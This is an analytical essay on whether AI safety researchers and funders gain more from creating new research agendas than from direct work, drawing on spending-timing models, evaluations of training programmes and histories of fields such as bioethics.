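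The Center bases its 20% discount on an estimate that mechanistic interpretability would have had 20% more researchers in 2023 if it had become an agenda one year earlier. The discount credits early researchers with attracting later ones. But the inequality already includes those later researchers in N, so counting the thirty people an agenda will employ and also discounting later years at the full 20% would count their contribution twice.

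The choice of topic can matter more than the number of participants. The Center valued a $65,000 competition on detecting trojans, hidden behaviours planted in a model, at 26 research years. It valued a hypothetical $50,000 competition on making models averse to power at 490 research years, because it considered the topic ten times as relevant. An agenda that directs the same people to a better problem would have a similar effect. But the relevance scores are the Center's own judgements, and it accepts that switching between two plausible views of relevance could change the final result by a factor of a thousand.

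Small effects on many people can also produce implausibly large totals. The Center credited a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference with 150 research years, or 29,000 per $1 million, about 170 times the figure for the funded scientist. The event cost about $15 per person, and the estimate assumes that it shifted each person's later research very slightly towards safety. Such a shift would be hard to detect, and the Center got its figures by asking people who had run the programmes. The same doubt applies to an estimate for a research agenda that multiplies a tiny g by a very large N.

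The Center calls most of its inputs first guesses made after a short moment of thought. Its model allows for students who never get a research job, but it treats students' chances of getting one as fixed. If a graduate of one programme takes a post that a graduate of another would have filled, the model can credit both programmes in full. This double counting is a bigger problem now that posts are scarce than it was in 2023.

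### Spending over time

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) examines how quickly funders should spend on artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety. Each year, the funders in the model choose how much to spend on research, spend on influence over AI developers, and save. Research and influence together determine how prepared people are for AGI. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

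With their preferred numbers, the stock of research R changes each year by

spending^0.3 × R^α − 0.03R

With an exponent of 0.3, doubling spending produces only 23% more new research. The final term represents research that becomes outdated. If α is positive, existing research makes new research easier, for example by breaking problems into parts that more people can work on. If α is negative, the field gets stuck on a few problems that only a few people can solve.

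α comes closest of any input in the four models to describing a research agenda. If α is 0.5, doubling the stock of research makes the same spending 41% more productive, and if it is −0.5, 29% less. Cook and Corlouer used zero because they did not know which effect was stronger, and thought anything from −1.5 to 1 was plausible. Both 0.5 and −0.5 led to faster spending than zero, and they could not yet explain the result for −0.5. The model also keeps α fixed, although research agendas are written to raise it.

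The best spending rate depended mainly on when AGI would arrive. If the median date was 2030, funders should have spent about 25 to 35% of their money each year for the rest of the decade. If it was 2050, the range was about 5 to 15%. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3%, and concluded that funders should spend more.

The evidence supports the direction of that advice more strongly than the size of the increase. When Cook later allowed for uncertainty in almost all the inputs, the best constant rate was only 4 to 6% a year. In a rival model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended rate never exceeded 5%, even with short timelines. Cook and Corlouer assumed that AI safety had $4 billion available, growing by 20% a year. More than half of the wealth behind these figures belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency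 exchange, FTX, went bankrupt the following month.

Their alternate model is closer to the choice an individual faces. People start with a stock of capacity, such as skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge, which grows by 40% a year at first and later by 20%. Direct work uses up this capacity, and the work loses half its value in about 17 months. If the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, people should start by using at most about 3% of their capacity a year. If it is 2030, they should start by using 5 to 10%.

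More surprisingly, the heaviest use should begin after the single most likely date for AGI. A commenter on the EA Forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* wondered whether this result was absurd enough to discredit the model. The result follows from the assumed growth. If capacity grows by 20% a year while the chance of AGI arriving falls by 10% a year, waiting a year multiplies the value of the effort by 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08. But if a shortage of mentors limits growth to 10%, as in an earlier example, the multiplier is 0.99 and waiting no longer helps.

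A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook 2022), compared AI timelines with medians of 2027 and 2039. Someone nearly certain of the wrong timeline could gain roughly 20 to 40% by switching to the right spending schedule, but changing one's confidence by less than 10 percentage points made little or no difference. Our researcher should therefore find out roughly which timeline she believes before choosing a slow project, but she gains little from refining the estimate.

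It is not always clear whether an activity builds capacity or uses it up. The EA Forum essay *patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* argues that most longtermist spending is investment, because it pays for research, careers and community-building that should bring in more resources later. Writing an agenda is also an investment, but an agenda differs from the capacity in Cook and Corlouer's model because thirty people can use it without using it up, while a researcher can spend a given year on only one project.

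Cook and Corlouer thought the biggest weakness of their model was its treatment of research done outside their community. Funders can ignore outsiders who do very little, but if outsiders do a great deal, the spending schedule hardly matters. They suggested an alternative model in which funders only speed up progress that would have happened anyway, so the main quantity would be advancement, or how much sooner that progress happens. This model looks more appropriate now that AI agents can do some safety research and companies have their own reasons to pay for it.

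### People and places

None of the four models has a separate limit on the number of useful places. A simple way to add one is to assume that

researchers at work = the smaller of people and places

Suppose a field has 600 places and 900 suitable people. Recruiting another hundred people adds no researchers, however long they would have stayed. An agenda that comes with money and supervision for thirty people adds thirty researchers, and their g is high because they would otherwise have left the field. If the field instead has 600 places and only 500 people, recruiting a hundred more adds a hundred researchers, and the agenda only moves people from one project to another.

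In 2015 Cotton-Barratt recommended agendas for a different reason. He thought that setting an agenda for direct work on existential risk was one of the best ways to attract people, because a lack of credible direct work was holding back interest, whereas global poverty already had proven interventions. He advised choosing work that showed credible ways to help, even if other work would have a larger effect in the short term. Technical AI safety now needs an agenda more to employ the people it already has than to attract interest. He also did not discuss the possibility that results that look credible to outsiders may be easiest to get on problems that matter little, which is Wentworth's complaint about the field.

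Recruitment and agendas can also depend on each other. If a field has exactly 600 people and 600 places, thirty more recruits or thirty more places alone would add no working researchers, but both together would add thirty. A funder who evaluated the recruitment and agenda proposals separately would therefore reject both.

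## What past attempts to build fields show

A funder comparing recruitment with direct work needs to know how many people a programme brings into a field and how many of them would have come anyway. AI safety programmes have published some evidence on both, but hardly any of it compares participants with similar people who did not take part. Evidence on attempts to create research agendas is scarcer and comes mostly from organisations founded by former trainees and from the histories of older fields.

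### What people say changed their careers

Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, has a team that tries to get more talented people working on global catastrophic risks. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In 2023 it asked 329 people who worked on these risks, or seemed likely to, which four influences had mattered most to their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), an essay by one of the team's grantmakers, reports that 60% named a programme or organisation the team funded. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 12% named effective altruism conferences. Respondents had no list to choose from, and some named a partner or their own curiosity.

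The grantmaker admits that the sample may be skewed. The team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do this kind of recruitment themselves. Respondents also knew that the grantmaker was running the survey, which may have reminded them of the programmes it pays for. The answers mostly describe what worked between 2020 and 2022, when many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now.

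The survey left out people who took part in a programme and then did something else, which is a bigger problem for anyone estimating returns. University groups were an important influence for 82 respondents, which would be impressive if 1,000 students had passed through those groups but poor if 50,000 had. The survey also cannot show how many of the 82 would have entered the field anyway. Each respondent could name four influences, so the same career could count towards the results of four programmes.

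Individual stories have the same difficulty. Neel Nanda, who now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at a trading firm. His list of influences includes a Harry Potter story he read at 14, a summer camp, a student group, a call with 80,000 Hours, three internships and a mentor at Anthropic. It is hard to say which of these he could have done without. Other people describe a change in timing. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker, thinks knowing people at Oxford who already worried about AI may have led her to take the subject seriously about six months sooner. Advancement of this kind is worth much less than a whole career.

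### Whether direct workers should switch

The essay's main claim is that many of the marginal hires at the larger AI safety organisations could found or help to start an organisation that recruits and trains others, and would achieve more that way. The grantmaker argues that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on the problem nearly doubles their own lifetime impact, and uses only a little of their time to do it. She cites the survey as evidence that such persuasion works often enough to rely on. She says she has no rigorous way to compare the result with direct work, and instead offers her intuition and that of some colleagues.

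The word "marginal" makes the claim more plausible. If a large organisation could have hired somebody nearly as good, k is small. But a person who can start an organisation and set its strategy may be hard to replace. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told the grantmaker that he did not know how many of these hires could do that, but thought those who could should strongly consider it. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt agreed that there was too little of this work, but wanted people doing direct research to spend more of their time on it. This avoids some of the trade-off, since a researcher who advises students one day a week still has most of her time for research.

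Commenters objected that training may come too late. One expected transformative AI in about 2028 and guessed that half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never become as good at research as AI systems. The grantmaker replied that many recruits, including some students, do useful work within a year. Another commenter thought that research accounts for little of the field's impact and that explaining the situation to people matters more. If so, recruits can be useful even if AI agents run better experiments. The objection about timing is strongest for programmes aimed at schoolchildren and for agendas that need years of specialist study.

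Others worried that recruits end up making AI more capable. One commenter imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, with a programme that sends 500 people to each side. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, which looks like progress. Adding one safety researcher increases the safety work done per year by 0.1%. If the deadline comes sooner in proportion to the number of capabilities researchers, adding ten of them shortens the available time by 0.1%. On that assumption, the programme breaks even if it sends ten people to capabilities for each one it sends to safety, and does harm if it sends more. A commenter from MATS put the break-even ratio for typical researchers nearer a hundred to one, and said that MATS alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job.

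That calculation treats everyone as average, which founders are not. Another commenter pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of early efforts to interest people in existential risk. If those efforts are to blame for the companies, the harm they did may outweigh the good done by all later programmes. The grantmaker answered that the efforts should then also get credit for the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk, without which the world would have faced the same dangers with less preparation. Counting alumni can't show whether the efforts did more harm than good, because that depends on how soon other people would have built the same companies.

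One commenter asked whether the argument includes what recruits give up, such as a decade of experience in public health. It should, because a public health worker's old job was also doing good, so she has a lower g when she moves to AI safety than an equally able programmer who leaves advertising.

Another suggested that a funder could get more people to try by promising potential founders a monthly stipend if they fail, paid until they find another decent job. This would address their fear that a failed attempt will leave them unemployed. Most would find a job quickly, so the promise would cost little. It could also help someone who wants to spend two years on a research agenda that may attract no other researchers.

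### How many would have come anyway

ML4Good, which runs bootcamps of about a week, published one of the more detailed evaluations in 2026. Of the 340 alumni it covers, about 186 now work in AI safety. ML4Good estimates that about half of this work would not be happening without the bootcamps, and that each additional full-time worker cost £9,000. Alumni have also founded at least 12 local groups, including one in Buenos Aires that grew from nothing in July 2024 to more than 350 members and six full-time jobs.

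The counterfactual half comes from the participants' own estimates. Jack S, ML4Good's programme director, says the organisation chose its measures before surveying alumni, reported how many responded, and tried to extrapolate to those who did not. It had no comparison group, but plans to add one for its next cohort. Without one, the estimate depends on whether participants can tell what they would have done without the programme, and those who enjoyed a week that changed their plans may give it too much credit.

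BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* estimated a much lower share using a different method. At the start of the course, 18 participants already worked on AI safety. By the time of the evaluation, 123 graduates did, or 37% of the cohort. BlueDot compared graduates' answers to a 2024 survey with the career plans they had given in 2022. It judged that only 20 of the 105 additional people would not be in the field without the course, and that the course had helped the other 85 enter sooner. Because the plans were recorded before the outcomes were known, they are better evidence than memory alone of what graduates would have done without the course.

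BlueDot counted 20 of its 105 new workers (19%) as additional, meaning they would otherwise have stayed out of the field, while ML4Good's figure is about 50%. ML4Good's bootcamps may have reached more such people, or the participants may have judged the effect more generously. ML4Good's figures imply a total cost of roughly £840,000 for 93 additional workers. If its true share were 19%, there would be 35, at about £24,000 each.

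Even £24,000 for training adds less than 5% to the cost of employing someone for five years at £100,000 a year. The programme's value therefore depends much more on whether the salary is new money for safety research or would otherwise have paid somebody else.

The 85 people whom BlueDot's course brought into the field sooner also count, but for less than 85 additional people would. If each entered six months early, they added about 42 years of work in total. If the 20 additional people each stay for five years, they add 100 years.

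Two other results show how much the success rate depends on who is counted. EffiSciences, the French nonprofit that created the ML4Good bootcamps, reached 700 students in its first year of AI safety work, and about 30 of them (4%) were turning towards careers in research or field-building. Many of the 700 had only a passing interest and were reached through lectures and hackathons, whereas bootcamps select people who are willing to give up a week. AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams, commissioned an assessment which estimated that 5 to 10% of participants became researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher. The assessment warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so even participants who suddenly moved into research afterwards might have done so without it.

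Many MATS participants were already involved in the field. MATS reports that when participants were asked what they would otherwise have done in the winter of 2023–24, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said independent alignment research with a mentor, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company outside alignment. Respondents could give more than one answer. For those who would have done alignment research anyway, the programme's contribution is how much it improved their work.

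### A comparison group

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Two reported how many people answered the survey behind their results, and one gave a full cost per outcome. At MATS, 46% of alumni responded, and 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would often have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be reporting how well it selects people as the effect of its programme.

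She proposes a regression discontinuity, which compares applicants who scored just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally able, so a later difference in their careers is probably due to the programme. An evaluator could use old application scores and check public profiles to see who was working full time on AI safety 18 months later. Programmes would not have to change their admissions, but they would need a legal basis for using the data.

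Evidence suggests that scores near the cutoff are a weak guide to how well researchers will perform. In a retrospective assessment that Thomas-Walters cites, a senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers on a ten-point scale and compared the ratings with earlier impressions. The average change was close to zero, but the standard deviation was 1.37 points. One of the two strongest performers had at first seemed below average.

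Small cohorts are the main practical obstacle. Suppose 60% of those just admitted later work in AI safety, against 45% of those just rejected. A study with 100 people in each group would barely detect this 15-point difference, because the margin of error is about 14 points. A programme with 30 places could not detect it. Thomas-Walters therefore wants programmes to pool their data.

The comparison could also show an effect even if the field had gained nobody. Suppose that 20 people who were narrowly admitted and 20 who were narrowly rejected compete for 20 posts. Without the programme, each group would get ten. With it, employers prefer the admitted candidates, who get 15 posts while the others get five. The study would find that the programme raised a participant's chance of a post from 25% to 75%, but the field would still have 20 workers. Thomas-Walters points out that a placement adds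 to the field only if the person would not have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the role. None of the 17 programmes had published anything on whether somebody equally good would have filled the role. The closest evidence she found was from 80,000 Hours, which counted 15 placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate.

Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied that the programme mainly aims to get strong people into AI safety careers faster. He also objected to a commenter's suggestion that MATS admit one cohort partly by lottery, because mentors volunteer their time and choose whom they work with. Thomas-Walters pointed out that her own design needs no lottery and can measure time to a first job.

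Someone who selects participants for ML4Good raised a more serious objection. He said the organisation runs a bootcamp of 15 mostly for the best three, who often seem to achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that a study of borderline applicants would provide no information about those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both may be right, in which case a funder can use a comparison at the cutoff to decide whether to pay for more places, but not whether to pay for the programme at all.

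### Redwood, MATS and the agendas that came out of them

Redwood Research and MATS both tried to increase the amount of safety research. Redwood hired people for its own projects, while MATS trained researchers for many mentors' agendas. Redwood grew quickly around its early projects and then shrank to a few people. Shlegeris, who has reason to prefer Redwood's approach, says it is very unclear which was better and that MATS looks at least competitive. He thinks any rule of thumb that would have steered people away from working on MATS in its early days has turned out badly.

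One reason is that MATS did not have to pick the right agenda. If one of twenty agendas fails, a programme that serves all of them loses a twentieth of its places, whereas an organisation built around a single agenda may have to find new work for everyone. The expected number of researchers can be the same in both cases, but the single agenda is riskier for the people who join it and for its funders.

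But Redwood contributed more than its later size suggests. In the 2023 career survey, nine people named Redwood as a main influence, seven of them because of its bootcamps, compared with six for MATS, which was still new. Max Nadeau went from teaching at a Redwood bootcamp to an internship there, and then to a job funding technical safety research. Gabriel Wu attended its interpretability bootcamp and later joined OpenAI's alignment staff. Such training counts towards g even if the agenda collapses.

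MATS has in turn produced new agendas. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 16 respondents (a fifth of the total) reported important results other than jobs and publications, and several had started organisations to pursue a particular agenda. Two of the founders gave quite different accounts of what would have happened without MATS.

Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, would not exist without MATS. He was already doing safety research on a grant when he joined MATS in early 2023. While there, he concluded that AI systems that deceptively appear aligned were the biggest problem, and that nobody was building tests for them. MATS gave him time to develop the agenda, run experiments and find his first colleagues. His mentor encouraged him, and charitable funders supplied the starting capital. All of this happened within an existing network, and an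 author working alone would have had to find a substitute for it.

Apollo might never have existed, but somebody would probably have written its agenda, because AI companies had their own reasons to test their models. Hobbhahn's claim is about the organisation, so it does not help estimate T.

Jesse Hoogland said that something like developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a network during training, would probably have emerged without MATS, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year. If such an agenda employs thirty people with a g of 0.5, starting it a year earlier is worth 15 researcher-years. This is one founder's guess about how much sooner the agenda began, but that is the relevant quantity, and his guess falls within the range that the evidence on simultaneous discovery suggests for a popular subject.

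Neither case gives s, because calculating it would require knowing how many other people at MATS developed an agenda that nobody took up.

### Bioethics

Older fields have longer records to study. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, looked for lessons that Open Philanthropy could apply to AI risk, and studied bioethics most closely. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Then heart transplants and other new treatments, along with scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took up the subject full time.

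Charitable foundations paid for much of the early work in bioethics. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, which hired researchers, ran workshops and published what became the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation funded the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Its early staff wrote the Belmont Report and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, two of the most influential documents in the field.

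Required courses in medical ethics spread quickly. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required one, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. Because almost no other textbook existed, the schools taught from the one the bioethicists had written, and generations of doctors learned to reason from its four principles. Ethics committees spread even faster. A survey published in 1983 found them in about 4% of larger hospitals, and by 1985 about 60% of hospitals had one.

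The foundations may have caused only part of this. The hospital committees multiplied after a presidential commission published a model bill for setting them up, and the courts and the government had their own reasons for seeking experts. Muehlhauser concludes that the funders did most of the obvious things and got lucky in how much effect they had. But the government could turn to bioethicists only because some had already spent years on the subject. This supports creating a research agenda before there is much demand for it, if the demand later arrives.

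Europe gives some idea of what would have happened in America without bioethicists. It had the same new treatments, but its medical societies had never given up their authority over ethics. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, describes how Dutch doctors negotiated rules on euthanasia directly with the legal authorities, and how Britain's health service quietly limited dialysis for older patients. Bioethicists had little say in either. America would presumably still have developed rules for transplants and dying patients, but doctors would have written them and probably have given less weight to patients' autonomy.

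If Europe is a fair guide, the foundations therefore brought the study of medical ethics forward by a few years at most. But their choice of people shaped its content for decades, and a count of researcher-years would miss most of that effect. The effect was good if the bioethicists' principles were better than the ones doctors would have chosen, but many doctors at the time thought they were worse.

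### Other fields, and the ones that never formed

Two of Muehlhauser's shorter case studies are cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology, which aims to build things atom by atom. Advocates of both appealed to the public before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. Cryobiologists and chemists became opponents, which plausibly held both fields back. Such opposition would be especially harmful to a research agenda short of mentors.

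Patient funding worked better for neoliberalism, whose backers spent decades developing economic ideas in universities and then spreading them. Muehlhauser cautions that those ideas happened to benefit large corporations and their owners, who could afford to fund them. Few wealthy groups profit in this way from research on preventing a catastrophe. The environmental and animal advocacy movements lacked such patrons and grew mostly on money from many small donors. In the conservative legal movement, a small group of funders succeeded after criticising and changing their own strategy, so a funder who had judged the movement by its first strategy would have given up too early.

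Muehlhauser concludes from these and other cases that the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, often work. But he chose his cases partly because good sources about them were available. Historians write about fields that exist, and successful fields have members who want to read their own history. A group that held three workshops in 1965 and then dispersed is unlikely to have left an archive. Cryonics and nanotechnology are unusual among failures because they did leave records, perhaps because their advocates sought so much publicity.

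The resulting bias could be large. Suppose that funders try to create 50 fields and ten succeed. Historians later describe eight of the successes and two of the failures. A reader of those histories would put the chance of success at 80%, when it was 20%. If an agenda would employ thirty people with a g of 0.2 for an extra year and a half, an attempt is worth 7.2 researcher-years at an 80% chance of success and 1.8 at 20%. An author who would give up two years of direct work to make the attempt should go ahead if the chance is 80%, but not if it is 20%.

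The same bias affects conclusions about methods. If all 50 funders paid for workshops, then the successful and failed fields all began with workshops. Someone who studied only the successes might think the workshops caused them.

Evaluations of current programmes have a milder form of the problem, because organisations choose whether to publish them. ML4Good wrote its assessment for a funding application and released it only after Thomas-Walters's audit. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has studied MATS in detail several times and never shared the results, and suggests that AI Safety Camp commissioned an outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money.

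A funder can avoid much of this bias by listing attempts before anyone knows how they will end. The 60 projects that the Alignment Project chose in its first round are one such list, and each MATS cohort is another. In five years, someone could count the people working on each proposed problem, including problems whose original researchers have returned to their old subjects.

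## The comparison worked through with numbers

The researcher with two free years can now compare her options using the inequality. Every input below is illustrative. Suppose her attempt has a one in five chance of producing a workable agenda (s = 0.2). If it does, thirty people work on it (N = 30), and each adds a fifth of a researcher-year annually beyond what they would otherwise have achieved (g = 0.2). She needs two years to write it (a = 2), others would create it at a rate of 0.2 a year (λ), and the deadline arrives at a rate of 0.1 a year (h). Then

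T = e^(−(0.2 + 0.1) × 2) / (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.549 / 0.3 = 1.83 years

s × N × g × T = 0.2 × 30 × 0.2 × 1.83 = 2.2 researcher-years

She gives up two years of direct work, of which she could expect to finish 1.8 before the deadline. The agenda is slightly ahead, by less than the error in any of the inputs. The other cases each change one or two inputs:

| Case | Inputs changed | T | Agenda | Direct work before the deadline |
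|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | None | 1.8 years | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Neglected subject | λ = 0.05 | 4.9 years | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Near deadline | h = 0.3 | 0.7 years | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Many people, little added by each | N = 100, g = 0.05 | 1.8 years | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The agenda with a hundred people does worse than the one with thirty and no better than direct work. If she counts the full two years she gives up, it does worse than direct work.

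These are averages over very different outcomes. In the first case she has an 80% chance of adding nothing and a 20% chance of adding about 11 researcher-years.

### Which inputs reverse the answer

The yield depends heavily on the rate at which others would create the agenda. Studies of simultaneous discovery suggested a rate of about 0.025 a year for an ordinary idea and perhaps 0.4 for a popular one. Moving from the lower rate to the higher one cuts the yield in the first case from 7.5 researcher-years to 0.9. An average rate is also a poor guide to a particular agenda, because a few discoveries have many independent discoverers. Li and colleagues found the same long-tailed pattern in three other collections, including 1,434 historical cases and 880 from a database of protein structures.

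The deadline can also change which option yields more. At the rate that roughly matches Ord's forecast for transformative AI (h = 0.045), the agenda yields 3.0 and direct work yields 1.9. If the median deadline is two years (h = 0.35), the agenda yields 0.7 and direct work yields 1.4.

The best evidence for N is the size of existing agendas. Arb Research estimated that 10 to 50 people work on unlearning (removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model), so 30 is a reasonable guess for an agenda with plenty of experiments to run. Most theoretical agendas had ten people or fewer, and with five people the yield is only 0.4. These figures cover only agendas that attracted somebody, so s has to account for the ones that attracted nobody.

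In the first case, the agenda breaks even when g is about 0.17. The surplus of trained people suggests a higher value, because many recruits would otherwise have found no safety work. Fixed budgets suggest a lower value, as do AI agents if they can solve the agenda's problems more cheaply. g is the only input that can be negative, and a negative g would make a successful agenda worse than a failed one.

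The evidence is weakest for s. Its break-even value is also about 0.17, or one in six, and nobody has the records to tell a one-in-five chance from a one-in-seven chance. Histories of successful fields are little help because they leave out most of the failures.

### Slow growth

The table assumes that 30 people start on the day the agenda is ready. In an earlier example, an agenda with one mentor had 3 recruits in its first year, then 6, 12 and 21, and didn't reach 30 until its fifth. A rival's agenda would presumably have grown just as slowly, so the slow start would make no difference without a deadline.

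Slow growth reduces the yield because the deadline may come before the agenda is full. If n(u) is the number of people u years after the start, the yield should be multiplied by

(h / N) × ∫ n(u) × e^(−hu) du, from u = 0 to infinity

When h is 0.1, the multiplier is 0.78, and the first case falls from 2.2 to 1.7, just below direct work. When h is 0.3, the multiplier is 0.50, and the near-deadline case falls from 0.9 to 0.4. The correction is larger if the rival is a company that could assign thirty engineers at once, because only the work done before the company arrives then counts. The first case then yields 1.1.

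### Inputs that move together

An obviously promising agenda is more likely to succeed, but other people can see its promise too. Suppose she is equally likely to find an obvious problem, with s and λ both at 0.35, or an obscure one, with both at 0.05, so that each still averages 0.2. The obvious problem yields 1.9 researcher-years and the obscure one 1.5, for an average of 1.7. If s and λ were unrelated, the average would be 3.5, so the correlation removes about half the value.

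The best evidence that promise attracts competition comes from structural biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) estimated each protein's potential by predicting its citations from facts scientists could know before starting. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely to be in a race between teams than proteins at the 10th. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers also expected more competition for projects described as having high potential. Citations measure importance more than the chance of success, so these results are only indirect evidence about s. The 60% difference is also much smaller than the sevenfold difference in the example.

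Hill and Stein also found that racing led teams to finish the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, with quality about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Haste can still be worthwhile for someone writing an agenda. If she finished in one year instead of two, the first case would yield 3.0 and she would give up half as much direct work. But if the rushed version had less than a 15% chance of success, it would yield less than the careful one.

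An agenda is valuable when s is high and λ is low. With s at 0.35 and λ at 0.05, it yields over 10 researcher-years. She might find such a problem through knowledge that few others have, for example if she trained in a discipline that hardly anyone in the field knows, but she is unlikely to find one among the problems everybody considers promising.

### Replacing her in the direct job

Giving up the direct job may also sacrifice less than the table suggests. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, an EA Forum essay, models how much more a successful applicant produces than the person she displaces. If talent is distributed exponentially, so that the best candidates are not vastly better than the rest, the difference is about the output of an average applicant, however many people apply. With 17 applicants for each place, roughly the ratio at MATS in summer 2026, a typical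 hire produces 3.8 times as much as an average applicant. She therefore adds about a quarter of what she produces, and k falls from 2 to about 0.5.

If talent is heavy-tailed, with a few candidates many times better than the rest, her success is a sign that she may be one of those few. The gap between her and the runner-up then grows with the number of applicants. With a Pareto tail of exponent 2, she adds half of what she produces, and k is about 1. Nobody has measured how talent is distributed in AI safety. The essay also assumes that employers can rank candidates perfectly. If they can't, the runner-up may be nearly as good or better, and k is smaller.

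These figures leave out what the displaced person does next. An earlier example that followed displaced workers through three projects gave a k of 0.6 or 1.4, depending on whether an outsider filled the last post. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* points out that an employer may also fail to fill the post at the same salary. 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that a job's direct impact is typically close to zero, and later apologised because it worried that it had discouraged people from joining high-impact organisations.

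After accounting for slow growth and the correlation between s and λ, the agenda yields about 1.3 researcher-years. In the three-project example, after allowing for the deadline, direct work is worth 0.5 if an outsider would fill the last post and 1.3 if the post would stay empty. The agenda is therefore worth much more in the first case and about the same in the second. Someone whose direct work nobody else could do would give up the full 1.8 by switching to the agenda, so they should keep doing that work.

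She may give up donations as well as her work. If she stops donating £10,000 a year to safety research while she writes the agenda, and a researcher costs £100,000 a year, k rises by 0.2.

### Personal fit

The result for an individual can differ severalfold from the average. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* cites a study of several fields in which the top 10% of performers made about half of all contributions and the bottom 50% made about 15%. On those figures, someone in the top tenth produces about five times the average, and someone in the bottom half about 0.3 times. Two years of direct work would be worth about 10 researcher-years from the first person and 0.6 from the second, before accounting for replacements. Some of that difference is luck and may not repeat.

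The choice depends on how good she is at one job compared with the other. In the interviews described earlier, Iterators ran experiments quickly on existing ideas and Connectors developed new lines of research. Suppose an Iterator produces twice the average in direct work and has a 10% chance of creating a workable agenda. With the other inputs from the first case, the agenda yields 1.1 and direct work 3.6. A Connector who produces half the average in direct work but has a 40% chance of creating a workable agenda would get 4.4 from the agenda and 0.9 from direct work. Both choices are clear, even though an average person is almost at break-even.

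It is hard for a researcher to know which kind she is. The best selection methods that 80,000 Hours lists, structured interviews and tests of job knowledge, have a correlation of only about 0.4 with later performance. At that correlation, someone who scores at the 90th percentile should expect to perform at about the 70th. Past success may also depend on colleagues. Star investment analysts tended to fall in the rankings after moving to another firm, and a researcher who has done well in a strong team may do worse when she writes an agenda alone.

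Fit can still outweigh a general ranking of the options. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit*, the top 30% of people in a career produce twice the average. Someone who expects to be in that group should prefer that career to one where she would be average, unless the other typically has more than twice the impact.

### A funder's portfolio

A funder can split its money between direct work and agendas, moving money to agendas until the next grant of either kind would achieve the same amount. Suppose possible attempts at an agenda are ranked from best to worst, and each would yield 6 researcher-years divided by its rank, so the first yields 6, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1.5. If funding each attempt means giving up 1.8 researcher-years of direct work, the funder should fund three, because the fourth would yield less than the work given up. A funder who looked only at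 the average would fund nine, because nine attempts yield an average of 1.9 each, even though the ninth yields only 0.7.

The funder also has to match people to the work. Cotton-Barratt argues that in a movement, the people best at direct work should do it, those best at growth should work on growth, and the relative value of the two decides where people with skills in between should work. So if agendas become more valuable, the best experimenters should usually stay where they are, and people who are almost equally good at both jobs should move first.

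Risk matters less to a funder than to an individual. One author has an 80% chance of spending two years on an agenda that nobody takes up. A funder who supports ten independent attempts has an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. That chance is much lower if all ten depend on the same assumption, such as companies letting outsiders study their best models.

Individuals may also start too few new agendas if left to themselves. In the model in *Maximizing the value of science* (Mandler 2011), each scientist picks the project with the highest expected value, which is nearly always in an existing successful field. But later scientists can abandon a new field if it fails, and many of them can build on it if it succeeds. Suppose an existing field offers projects worth 0.2 each, while the first project in a new field is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. If it is worth 1, each of ten later scientists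 can expect to add another 1. If it is worth −1, they work in the old field instead. The eleven scientists produce a total of 2.2 if they all stay in the old field, and an expected total of 6 if the first one tries the new field. The first scientist still prefers the old field, because the expected value of her own project is 0.2 there and zero in the new field.

Mandler illustrates this with particle physics. By the late 1960s most particle physicists had turned to the bootstrap model, a fashionable theory. A group of relatively isolated Soviet physicists kept working on gauge fields, which later became the basis of the standard model. A funder could similarly pay a few people to pursue agendas that most of the field considers unpromising. Mandler's model assumes that scientists never duplicate each other's work. Mandler also finds that scientists who seek citations can start too many new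 fields as well as too few.

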